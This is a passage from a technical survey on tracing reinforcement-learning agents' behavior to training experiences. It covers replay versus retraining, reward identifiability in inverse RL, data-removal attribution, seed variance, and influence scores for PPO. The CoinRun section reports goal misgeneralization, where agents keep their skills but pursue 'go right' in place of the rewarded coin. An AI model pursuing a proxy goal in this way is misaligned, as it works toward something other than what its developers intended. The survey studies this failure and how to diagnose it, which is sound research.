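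The reversal can also occur when the learner skips the first update entirely. With a second step size of 1.5 and a 95 percent chance that arm 0 gives a reward, skipping the update raises the final $p$ by 0.01 on average over the logged futures but lowers it by 0.22 when the learner collects new data. Someone relying on replay would conclude that the first reward slightly discouraged arm 1, even though it was a major reason for the learner's preference for that arm.

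Rege's main text instead attributes the reversal to a zero reward that steers the learner toward the better arm, but under the paper's own update rule, a zero reward changes nothing. The proof is sound but depends on an unusually large step, so it shows that replay can get the sign wrong, not that this happens often.

### When logged data are enough

The impossibility result relies on an environment that responds directly to the learner's internal state. In many tasks, the environment responds only to the learner's actions, and Rege shows that logged data can then reveal the recollection effect. The main example is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some information before each choice. For instance, a news site might have a visitor's location before choosing a headline.

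The calculation reweights the logged futures. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the action probabilities of the original and altered learners, the altered learner's probability of a future $c$ is

$$Q'(c) = Q(c) \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi'_s(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here $x_s$ is the information available in round $s$ and $a_s$ is the action taken. The probabilities of the contexts and rewards cancel because they are the same for both learners. In the two-armed bandit, the factor for a second pull of arm 1 is 0.5/0.731, or 0.684. The logged chance of a rewarded pull of arm 1 is 0.44, and multiplying it by this factor gives 0.30, the altered learner's chance in the table. The full calculation recovers the effect of −0.21 without running the altered learner.

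For the method to work, the researcher must know exactly how the learner updates its state and chooses its actions. Any future that the altered learner could produce must also have been possible for the original learner, and the logs must contain enough information to calculate the quantity being measured. The method fails if contexts or rewards also depend on the learner's state in an unknown way, for example if a program chose the agent's next tasks from its value estimates by an unrecorded rule.

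The hardest condition to meet is that the researcher needs the whole distribution of logs that begin in the same way. A developer usually has one log, which in the bandit would be a single row of the table. Long runs are also difficult because the ratios multiply. If each of 1,000 logged actions were 1 percent less likely under the altered policy, the log's weight would be 0.00004. An estimate from a limited number of logs could then depend almost entirely on a few of them.

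### When replay is a good approximation

For the two-armed bandit, Rege also proves that the gap between the recollection effect and the average replay effect is small when the learner takes small steps. The result applies to small changes in an update's strength. It assumes that $p$ always stays between $c$ and $1-c$ for some positive $c$, and that no step size exceeds $c/(1-c)$. The gap is then at most

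$$\frac{L\,(T-t)}{16c^{3}}\;\eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T}\eta_u$$

where $L$ limits how fast the measured quantity can change with $p$. For a fixed number of rounds, a step size ten times smaller makes this limit a hundred times smaller. If the learner in the table used a step size of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the average replay effect would be −0.0243 and the recollection effect −0.0249. Replay would miss about 2.5 percent of the effect instead of 25 percent.

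However, the limit also grows with roughly the square of the number of remaining rounds. Halving the step size and training for twice as many rounds leaves the limit about the same, so small steps alone don't guarantee accurate replay over a long run. A later section covers a related bound that Liu and colleagues prove for PPO-style training.

A researcher can also compromise between replay and full recollection by letting the altered learner's policy determine the data for a short window of rounds. After that, the data follow the probabilities of the original run. The error is the sum of the contributions from the rounds outside the window. A round contributes little if the effect of the altered update has mostly faded by then, if what remains of it barely changes the data, or if the final result depends little on which data come next. A short window is therefore reasonable when at least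 one of these conditions holds in each later round.

### What behavior reveals about a goal

Some explanations cite a goal instead of individual training experiences, such as "the agent jumped because it wants the coin." A goal can summarize the result of training in a few words, and a correct summary also predicts what the agent will do next. But an agent's behavior is usually compatible with many goals.

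Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from observed behavior. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identifies the main obstacle: many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, if the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. They also favor rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules select one candidate, but that isn't evidence that the agent was trained on it.

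In a simple case, an agent walks along a corridor of three squares: start, middle and goal. The discount factor is 0.9, and reaching the goal ends the episode. Reward A gives 1 for reaching the goal. Reward B gives 0.9 for reaching the middle, nothing for reaching the goal, and a penalty for staying in the middle or turning back. The last column shows how much less return each move earns than the best move from the same square, if the agent acts optimally afterward.

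| Move | Reward A | Reward B | Lost return under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stay at start | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in middle | 0 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −1 | 0.19 |

Each mistake lowers the agent's return by the same amount under both rewards, so they favor the same behavior. One person could say that the agent walks through the middle to reach the goal, and another that it walks to the middle for the reward there and then leaves by the only exit without a penalty. No observation of the agent in this corridor could show which explanation is right.

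Reward B is an example of potential shaping, which gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so rebuilding the corridor wouldn't help tell the rewards apart either, as long as the discount factor stayed the same. This ambiguity undermines claims about what the agent values, but not predictions of what an optimal agent will do.

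*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited observation of an agent's behavior. If the agent always acts optimally, any reward with the same best actions fits. An agent that makes worse mistakes less often reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad it is. Even then, observation can't rule out rewards that differ from the true one by potential shaping, or by redistributing reward among an action's chance outcomes without changing the average.

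Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes can lead to wrong predictions, even if the average reward stays the same. Suppose a machine drops an apple or an orange with equal probability when a button is pressed. A reward of 1 for either fruit and a reward of 2 for apples only both average 1 per press, so they produce the same behavior. If the machine later drops only oranges, a press is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions have changed, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can assign any value to those actions. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, as they do in this example.

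Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, observing the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity about its reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an agent with this bonus and an agent whose preferences fluctuate for hidden reasons can produce identical data, so an observer may be unable to tell why an agent's choices are random.

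The developer usually knows the reward used in training, but the agent may not have learned to pursue it in every situation. The flawed grid agent moves into the hole because its starting estimate was arbitrary and it had too little practice on the bottom row. The same move would be optimal if falling in from that square earned a reward, so an observer could conclude that the agent wants to fall. Any policy is optimal under some reward, so a goal that fits the behavior is only weakly supported by that fit. To distinguish between rival goals, a tester needs a situation in which they call for different actions, such as a CoinRun level with the coin somewhere other than the end.

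Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. In its original environment, treatment 1 succeeds 60 percent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40 percent. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure.

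Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how the treatments work, both of which match all the original data. In one model, when blood pressure is fixed, treatment 1 succeeds 80 percent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20 percent of the time. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40 percent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80 percent of the time. The system's choice depends on which model it has learned, and we can't determine that from its past behavior. They also derive the exact criterion for when past behavior does rule out a choice. This criterion is easier to meet when the new condition was already common in the original environment.

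## Experiments that change the training and compare the agents

The most direct way to find out whether something in training caused a behavior is to train again without it. For the flawed grid agent, a developer could repeat the training with random starting squares and then put the new agent in the bottom left corner. If it reaches the goal, the fixed starting square was probably one of the causes. But another difference between the two training runs, such as the seed, could have moved the flaw on its own.

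### Retraining without a group of episodes

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to offline training. Retraining once for every episode would take too long, so they delete groups of similar episodes and retrain once for each group.

A sequence network first processes each episode and produces a list of numbers for every observation, action and reward. The average of these lists summarizes the episode. A clustering algorithm then groups similar summaries and sets the number of groups. The 60 episodes of the grid task formed 10 clusters. Deshmukh and colleagues cut the Seaquest episodes into 30-step pieces, which formed 8 clusters, and the episodes of the running robot HalfCheetah into 25-step pieces, which formed 10. Some clusters had a recognizable theme, such as falling into lava, refilling oxygen or taking long strides.

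They then train one new agent without each cluster, keeping the algorithm, initial weights and settings the same. To explain a decision in state $s$, they compare the original agent's action with the action of each new agent:

$$K(s) = \arg\max_{j}\; \text{dist}\bigl(\pi(s), \pi_j(s)\bigr), \qquad c(s) = \arg\min_{j \in K(s)} W(\bar{d}, \bar{d}_j)$$

Here $\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_j$ is the policy trained without cluster $j$. The candidates $K(s)$ are the clusters whose removal changes the action most. The method attributes the action to the candidate $c(s)$ whose removal changes the dataset least. It measures this change as the distance $W$ between a summary of all the data, $\bar{d}$, and a summary of the data left after removing cluster $j$, $\bar{d}_j$. For example, if the original agent moves right, but the agent trained without cluster 3 and the agent trained without cluster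 7 both move down, the method attributes the action to whichever of the two clusters changes the dataset less when removed.

As written, this rule always selects a cluster. If no removal changes the action, all the distances tie at zero and the method attributes the action to the cluster that matters least to the dataset. An action can also change by chance. If each of ten retrained agents had a 10 percent chance of choosing a different action for reasons unrelated to the missing cluster, at least one would do so 65 percent of the time. Starting from the same weights doesn't prevent this, because a small change in the data can change the course of training. A useful control would be to retrain on all the data with several seeds and count how often the action changes.

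Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. One original claim was that agents trained on fewer episodes assign a lower value to the starting state. In the grid task, this value was 0.307 with all the data and 0.287 without the most-blamed cluster, which fits the claim. The values for Seaquest differed from the original ones. The claim failed for HalfCheetah and for Q*Bert, an Atari game absent from the original work, where removing the most-blamed cluster raised the value from 1.075 to 1.118.

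Abdel Sadek and colleagues also could not support the original claim about human judgments. Deshmukh and colleagues had asked people which episodes led to a decision in a simple navigation task and reported that people answered incorrectly about 30 percent of the time. They treated the method's answer as correct, so the disagreements could equally reflect errors by the method. A second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024), affirmed the method's effectiveness but found its explanations harder for people to interpret in more complex environments.

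### What a lower value can show

The drop from 0.307 to 0.287, about 6.5 percent, may have occurred because the removed cluster taught the agent something important or because the agent had less data. With 60 episodes in 10 clusters, removing one cluster removes a tenth of the data on average. To separate these explanations, a researcher could delete the same number of randomly chosen episodes and compare the results.

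The value is also a forecast rather than a measured return. Deleting episodes that ended badly could raise the forecast without improving the agent's play, so even the rise in Q*Bert doesn't show that the cluster was harmful. A change in the value of the starting state also gives little information about any one decision, because a cluster could determine the agent's action in many states where the choice barely affects the return.

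In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) address the first problem for agents with two objectives, such as a robot that should run fast and save energy. They warn that if removing a cluster worsens both results, the cause may just be poorer training data. They give more weight to clusters whose removal improves one result and worsens the other. For example, if a robot trained without a cluster of long leaps runs more slowly but uses less energy, a general loss of skill is a less likely explanation.

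However, their agents learn from recordings of the finished agent, not from its original training data. The experiment therefore shows which behaviors a copy has to see to match the original's balance of speed and energy, but not which experiences gave the original that balance.

### Removing an experience or only its penalty

Deleting an episode removes everything the agent could have learned from it. If a car leaves the road and gets a penalty, the episode contains both the information that the action led off the road and the penalty. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) separates the two for a driving agent in the CARLA simulator.

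The agent stores its action values in a table and chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals. It trained in six stages, the last on a 232-meter loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The training log contains every update and its step size, so replaying the log from the same initial table reproduces the trained agent exactly. Irfan and colleagues can also replay the log without the updates for bad experiences, such as collisions or leaving the road, or keep those updates and remove only the penalties. For each stage, they edit only that stage's log and keep the effects of earlier stages. The results table shows how many of 40 test runs reached the goal.

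| Stage | Full log | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the edits changed the result by at most two runs. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than skipping the experiences, probably because the agent still received the ordinary reward for making progress in the steps where the penalties were removed and so could learn to favor dangerous actions.

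Irfan and colleagues also looked for the experiences behind single decisions. They took 47 decisions that an altered agent made shortly before failing and where the original agent would have acted differently. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the original agent's choice if the experiences or their penalties were removed. In 46 cases, they found a group whose removal, or loss of penalties, made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. In 25 cases, doing this to a single experience was enough to change the choice.

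In one case, the agent steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead. During episode 435 of training, accelerating in that state had taken it off the road. Trained on the full log, the agent valued steering left 6.14 points above accelerating. Removing the penalty from that experience shrank the gap to 0.48, and removing the whole experience put accelerating ahead by 1.49. The experience therefore shifted the comparison by 7.63 points, with 5.66 due to the penalty and 1.97 to the rest of the record, including the end of the episode.

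As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere in the log, which never changed the decision. This is a weak control for an agent that uses a table, because updates to unrelated states rarely affect the state where the decision was made. A stricter control removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state. That changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so some of the choices did not depend on bad experiences alone.

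They also tested whether the explaining experiences affected the agent's driving. In nine usable runs, an altered agent drove up to the explained decision and the original agent then took over. The original agent reached the goal in three of these runs, but in none without the explaining experiences. In the six runs that failed with or without those experiences, the takeover came only one to four steps before the car left the road.

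The replay is exact only for a frozen log, so the experiment measures the replay effect and not the recollection effect. An agent that had not learned to avoid the edge of the road would probably have driven off it more often and recorded more of those experiences. A rule-based teacher also took over in some training episodes, and it would have intervened at different moments. Retraining with fresh data might therefore produce a capable driver even when training on the edited log produces one that never reaches the goal.

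Skipping an update isn't neutral either, because the agent may keep an arbitrary initial value. In CliffWalking, a small test task, an agent trained on the full log valued the step off the cliff at about −109. When training skipped the bad experiences, that value stayed at its initial 0 and the agent kept walking off the cliff. In FrozenLake, the edit changed nothing because a fall earns 0, so there was no penalty to remove.

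Irfan and colleagues point out other weaknesses. They skipped about 22 percent of the full task's updates but did not test skipping as many ordinary ones, so some of the drop from 33 successes to 0 may come from the amount of training lost. Many of the agent's choices were also nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so a small edit could reverse them. Each stage had only one training run.

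### Moving the coin

Researchers can also change the environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places to find out whether they had learned to reach the coin or just to go right.

The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but used them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from an ordinary failure in a new environment, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

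Moving the coin after training shows what the agent learned to do. To find out why it learned this, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some training levels. When they did this in just 2 percent of the levels, agents missed the coin much less often, and raising the percentage helped more. The reward stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the coin's fixed position caused the agents to ignore it. The result also supports varying the coin's position in a few training levels as a practical remedy, since that was enough to make "go right" a worse strategy than "reach the coin."

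*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten seeds. Agents trained with a fixed coin again went to the end of the level. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in new levels. The replication makes it unlikely that the original result came from one algorithm or a few unusual runs.

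An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving diagonally down and right collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding enemies and lava.

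Langosco and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the visible coin more often than that, so the agents may have had a weak tendency to collect it. Shah, Varma and colleagues found almost identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not.

The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times. But the value network's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. Someone relying on those estimates to explain the behavior would have identified the wall as the goal and predicted the wrong behavior.

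### Credit for an algorithm

When a new training algorithm produces better agents, its inventors usually credit its main idea. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation for PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older method PPO was meant to improve on. Both limit how far the policy can change in one update, PPO by clipping and TRPO by constraining the average change in the policy's action probabilities.

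The standard PPO program also contained nine details that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. They included rescaling the rewards, normalizing the observations and gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The usual TRPO program lacked them. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with each algorithm, with and without such details, on three simulated robots. Each average reward in the table comes from at least 80 agents.

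| Algorithm | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The first and last rows compare the two standard programs, and PPO did better on all three tasks. When both algorithms had the extra details, or neither did, the result depended on the task. With the details, TRPO did clearly better on Humanoid, and without them the two were about equal on Walker2d. The details raised the average reward in every comparison.

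Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping, after searching for a good combination of the other details. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, and on every task it beat the version that had clipping but lacked those details. This qualifies the result of Schulman and colleagues, whose agents did far worse without any limit on the update. Clipping can help under some settings, but it isn't essential for good performance, and other details may also keep the updates from becoming too large.

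Different implementations of the same algorithm can vary just as much. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. Someone who compared a new algorithm with the weakest implementation could report a large improvement that came only from the choice of implementation.

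### Differences between identical runs

Henderson and colleagues also trained ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and divided them into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked like those of two different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one may have been unusually uneven. But a researcher who runs each algorithm only five times can't tell whether those runs are typical. At the time, it was not uncommon for papers to average fewer than five runs or report only the best ones.

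Current advice is stricter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result from one seed as an anecdote. The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between seeds and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. The usual formula for comparing two averages is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs for each version, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, and $\delta$ is the true difference. The two constants correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points, each version needs 16 runs to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 and 99 for a gain of 2. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same numbers for the reinforcement training of language models and adds that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.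 It also warns against using the wrong kind of variation. For example, the amount a score fluctuates within one run does not show how different the next run would be.

Results from a few training runs can look reliable by luck. *CRAX* (2026) compares results from 3 and 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. On two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later ones differed. A researcher could not have detected this from the three-seed interval alone. The benchmark's main results use ten seeds, which leaves an uncertainty of about 5 percent of the average score on the easiest tasks and 30 percent on the hardest.

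*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares versions of its method carefully. It runs every version with the same 50 seeds and averages the 50 differences between matching runs. To calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, it draws 50 seeds at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this 50,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95 percent of the averages. Matching the seeds removes some irrelevant variation, but two versions that soon choose different actions will also encounter different random events.

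Testing many possible causes creates further false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a researcher who tests 20 irrelevant factors can expect one of them to look important. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. The same correction would apply to a method that retrains an agent without each of ten clusters in turn and then identifies the cause as the cluster whose removal made the largest difference.

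Choosing the settings adds another source of error, because a lucky run can make a poor setting look good. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that incorrect rankings were not uncommon even with 30 runs in small tasks. A researcher may also spend more effort tuning a new method than the older method it is compared with. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running these experiments, covers such experimenter bias as well as the statistics.

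### The cost of retraining and the problem of interacting factors

Each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Comparing two versions with 16 runs each would take 960 hours, or 40 days on one processor, and would test only one possible cause. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) used more than 250,000 experiments to examine a broad set of design choices on five simulated robots.

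The results also show what a kind of training tends to produce. Suppose 18 of 20 grid agents trained with random starting squares avoid the hole, compared with 8 of 20 trained with a fixed start. This would show that the fixed start makes the flaw more common, but not that a particular agent that failed would have avoided the hole if trained with random starts. It might have failed anyway, as two of the random-start agents did. To find out, we would have to retrain that agent with random starts and keep the other chance events the same, but those events change as soon as the agent visits different squares.

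Changing one factor at a time can also mislead when factors interact. The measured effect of each factor then depends on which is changed first, and neither order is the correct one. In Engstrom and colleagues' Walker2d results, standard PPO scored 501 points more than standard TRPO. Starting from standard TRPO, switching the algorithm first lowered the score by 56 points, and adding the implementation details then raised it by 557. Adding the details first raised the score by 259 points, and switching the algorithm then raised it by another 242.

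By Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the changes can be made, the details contribute 408 points and the algorithm 93. For Humanoid, the details contribute 288 points and the algorithm −68. But these averages can hide how much the algorithm's effect depends on the details. On Humanoid, changing from TRPO to PPO adds 88 points without the details and subtracts 224 with them, so a developer needs to know which details the program already includes.

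The effect of changing the network can likewise depend on the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues' PPO agents averaged 2,790 on Hopper with a small network and only 61 with a larger one. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 33 times as much, so it might have worked well with a lower learning rate or tighter clipping. The experiment therefore doesn't show that large networks are unsuitable for the task.

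Clusters of training data can also substitute for each other, as steps in an episode can. If two clusters both contain falls into lava, removing one at a time would make both seem unimportant. Testing every combination would reveal the overlap, but ten clusters would require 1,024 training runs, even with one seed per combination. Engstrom and colleagues only had enough computing power to test every combination of four of PPO's nine details.

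## Estimating the influence of experience without retraining

A PPO run can use millions of records, far too many to retrain without each one. Gradient-based training-data attribution instead estimates a record's influence from the training updates. The influence is positive if the record's update pushed the policy in a direction that raises some target, such as the probability of a certain move, and negative if that direction lowers it.

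### Comparing two directions

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the network, showing how fast some quantity would change if that weight increased slightly. In each update, the training program adds up the gradients of the records in a small batch and moves the weights in that direction. If $\theta_j$ is the list of weights before update $j$, $\eta_j$ the step size, $L(\theta,z)$ the training objective for record $z$, and $f$ the target, then

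$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j + \eta_j \sum_{z \in B_j} \nabla L(\theta_j, z)$$

$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot(\theta_{j+1}-\theta_j) = \eta_j \sum_{z \in B_j} \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j, z)$$

The first line is the update for batch $B_j$, and the second treats the target as a straight slope over that short step. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives a positive number when the two directions broadly agree. Each record contributes one term to the last sum. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020 for supervised learning, adds up a record's terms over every update that used it:

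$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j:\,z \in B_j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j, z)$$

Suppose the grid agent is beside the goal and a single weight, the logit of moving up, sets the probability that it moves up rather than right. The weight starts at 0, so each move has a probability of 0.5. A fall with an estimated advantage of +0.3 has a gradient of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the target is the log probability of moving up, its gradient is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the fall's estimated influence is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The actual increase in log probability is 0.072, close to the estimate.

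A record from one square would have no influence on any other square in a table, but the squares share weights in a network, so a record can get credit for a decision in a situation that looks quite different.

The estimate is good only for small steps, and it ignores what later updates do to the change. The score depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without using a target, rivaled TracIn-type scores, and that results for single rollouts changed from seed to seed.

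### One round of PPO at a time

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to PPO by treating each training round separately. Within a round, the agent has already collected its records, so the loop between policy and data doesn't arise. A record's score is the sum over the updates in that round that used it:

$$I(z) = \sum_{j:\,z \in B_j} \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j, z)$$

They use two targets:

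$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

The action target is for questions about one action in one state. The return target replaces the return itself, which varies too much between episodes to give steady scores. The return target rises when the policy becomes more likely to take actions with a positive estimated advantage $\hat{A}^{\text{ref}}$ and less likely to take the others. The reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, so the same records are used for both training and evaluation.

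This avoids collecting extra data, but an error in the advantage estimates can then affect both sides of the comparison. In the grid agent's first round, nothing contradicted the falls' estimated advantage of +0.3, so the return target would count moving up from the square beside the goal as a good move. If the policy were stored in a table, the falls would even score as helpful.

Hu and colleagues reply that errors in single records matter little as long as PPO is improving the agent overall. But in their results for the driving task Highway, ordinary training made the agent worse in round 9, and removing the records with negative scores in that round sometimes lowered the return further.

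### What the harmful records have in common

Hu and colleagues found misleading advantage estimates among the most harmful records in both FrozenLake and MiniGrid. In MiniGrid, an agent that sees only the area in front of it has to find a goal. In several of the lowest-scoring records, the estimated advantage was positive even though the agent turned or moved away from the goal.

To check this systematically in FrozenLake, they estimated each move's true advantage by averaging the returns that followed it. Many of the lowest-scoring records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, and the errors were often large. The highest-scoring records tended to have estimates that agreed with these averages.

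If these records are harmful because their estimates are wrong, removing those whose estimates have the wrong sign should help even without influence scores. In FrozenLake, this rule worked about as well as filtering by influence. In MiniGrid, it did no better than ordinary PPO and sometimes did worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent visited each situation in MiniGrid too rarely to measure its true advantage, or that the influence scores also reflect other kinds of harm. The explanation is therefore well supported in FrozenLake, but the evidence for it in MiniGrid is mainly examples.

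For a developer, such a finding moves the blame from the event to the estimate, as with the grid agent's early falls.

### How influential records change during training

Hu and colleagues used the action target to track how the agent in Highway learned to slow down when close behind another car. They looked at which records had the most positive scores in each round.

Early in training, the top records were those in which the agent slowed down and the estimated advantage was positive, or took another action and the estimate was negative. The traffic situation hardly mattered. Later, the top records came mostly from similar situations, with the car close behind another. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero, and the top records showed little pattern beyond the original link between action and advantage.

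They measured the change with a quantity called roughness:

$$\text{Roughness} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p_{ab}\,(s_a - s_b)^2$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the scores of two records, scaled so that the largest score is 1, and $p_{ab}$ is the weight of the pair. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for pairs of records that the fully trained network represents in similar ways. Roughness is low if similar records have similar scores. It was high at first, fell sharply in the second phase and then stayed low with small fluctuations. The same sequence occurred in Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

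The link between action and advantage partly follows from the formula. Any record that makes slowing down more likely will score well if the network responds to the record's situation as it does to the target situation, and early in training, it may hardly distinguish between situations. The shift toward similar situations is more informative because it suggests when the agent began to tie the action to its context.

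### Removing the records with negative scores

To test the scores, Hu and colleagues removed records with negative return scores from a single round, went back to the policy at the start of that round and trained it on the rest. This usually produced a better agent than training on all the records, while removing a similar number at random usually produced a worse one.

They then filtered every round of training. Depending on the task, the agent needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, and it usually ended up with a higher return. Random filtering again did worse than no filtering. Each result is an average over three seeds. For each task, the researchers tried removing several different shares of the records and then chose one.

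In LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, removing the worst eighth of the negatively scored records saved an average of 28 percent of the training rounds, while removing all of them saved only 9 percent. Hu and colleagues think this is because the influences of individual records don't add up. Two records can each look harmful alone, yet removing both may take away something the agent needs.

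The method also worked on a 2.7-billion-parameter language model being trained to write less toxic text. With about half the data removed in each round, the model matched ordinary PPO in a third of the rounds and a sixth of the running time. This required a new target based on the probability of the whole answer. With the original return target, the model improved faster at first but ended up no better than with ordinary PPO.

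All these interventions used targets based on reward, so they support the return scores but don't directly test the action scores, which would explain a particular move. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A negative score shows that a record pushed the policy in a bad direction, but it doesn't show how the agent would have turned out without that record.

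### Targets for whole behaviors

Some failures don't show up in any single action. *BXRL* gives the example of a music service that plays the same song in response to 10 percent of requests. Each time, the song is a reasonable choice, so explaining any one choice wouldn't reveal the problem.

*BXRL* therefore defines a behavior as a number $m(\pi)$ that rises as the policy shows more of it. For tailgating, the measure could be

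$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\bigl[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. For the flawed grid agent, it could be the average probability of moving into the hole from the four squares around it. If that probability is 0.9 in the square beside the goal and 0.02 in the other three, the measure is 0.24.

Because the observations are fixed, the measure depends on the network only through its action probabilities and has a gradient. It can then replace Hu and colleagues' target:

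$$I(z) = \nabla m(\pi_\theta)\cdot\nabla L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta, z)$$

A positive score would mean that a record strengthened the behavior in that round. Adding up the scores round by round could show when the behavior arose.

So far this is only a proposal. The researchers built a driving simulator for such work and chose six observations in which a lane change or speeding up had led to a crash within two steps. They tracked the average probability of those actions during training, but did not trace it to training records. In that run, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right, then drove faster and crashed more often. They attribute the change to the reward, since the extra speed gained more reward than the additional crashes lost.

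Choosing the observations is difficult. A measure of overtaking that uses a gap of 20 meters could miss an agent that always waits until the gap is 10 meters. An agent may also never encounter some of the chosen observations, so its probabilities for them may be arbitrary. Even with well-chosen observations, the scores would cover only one round.

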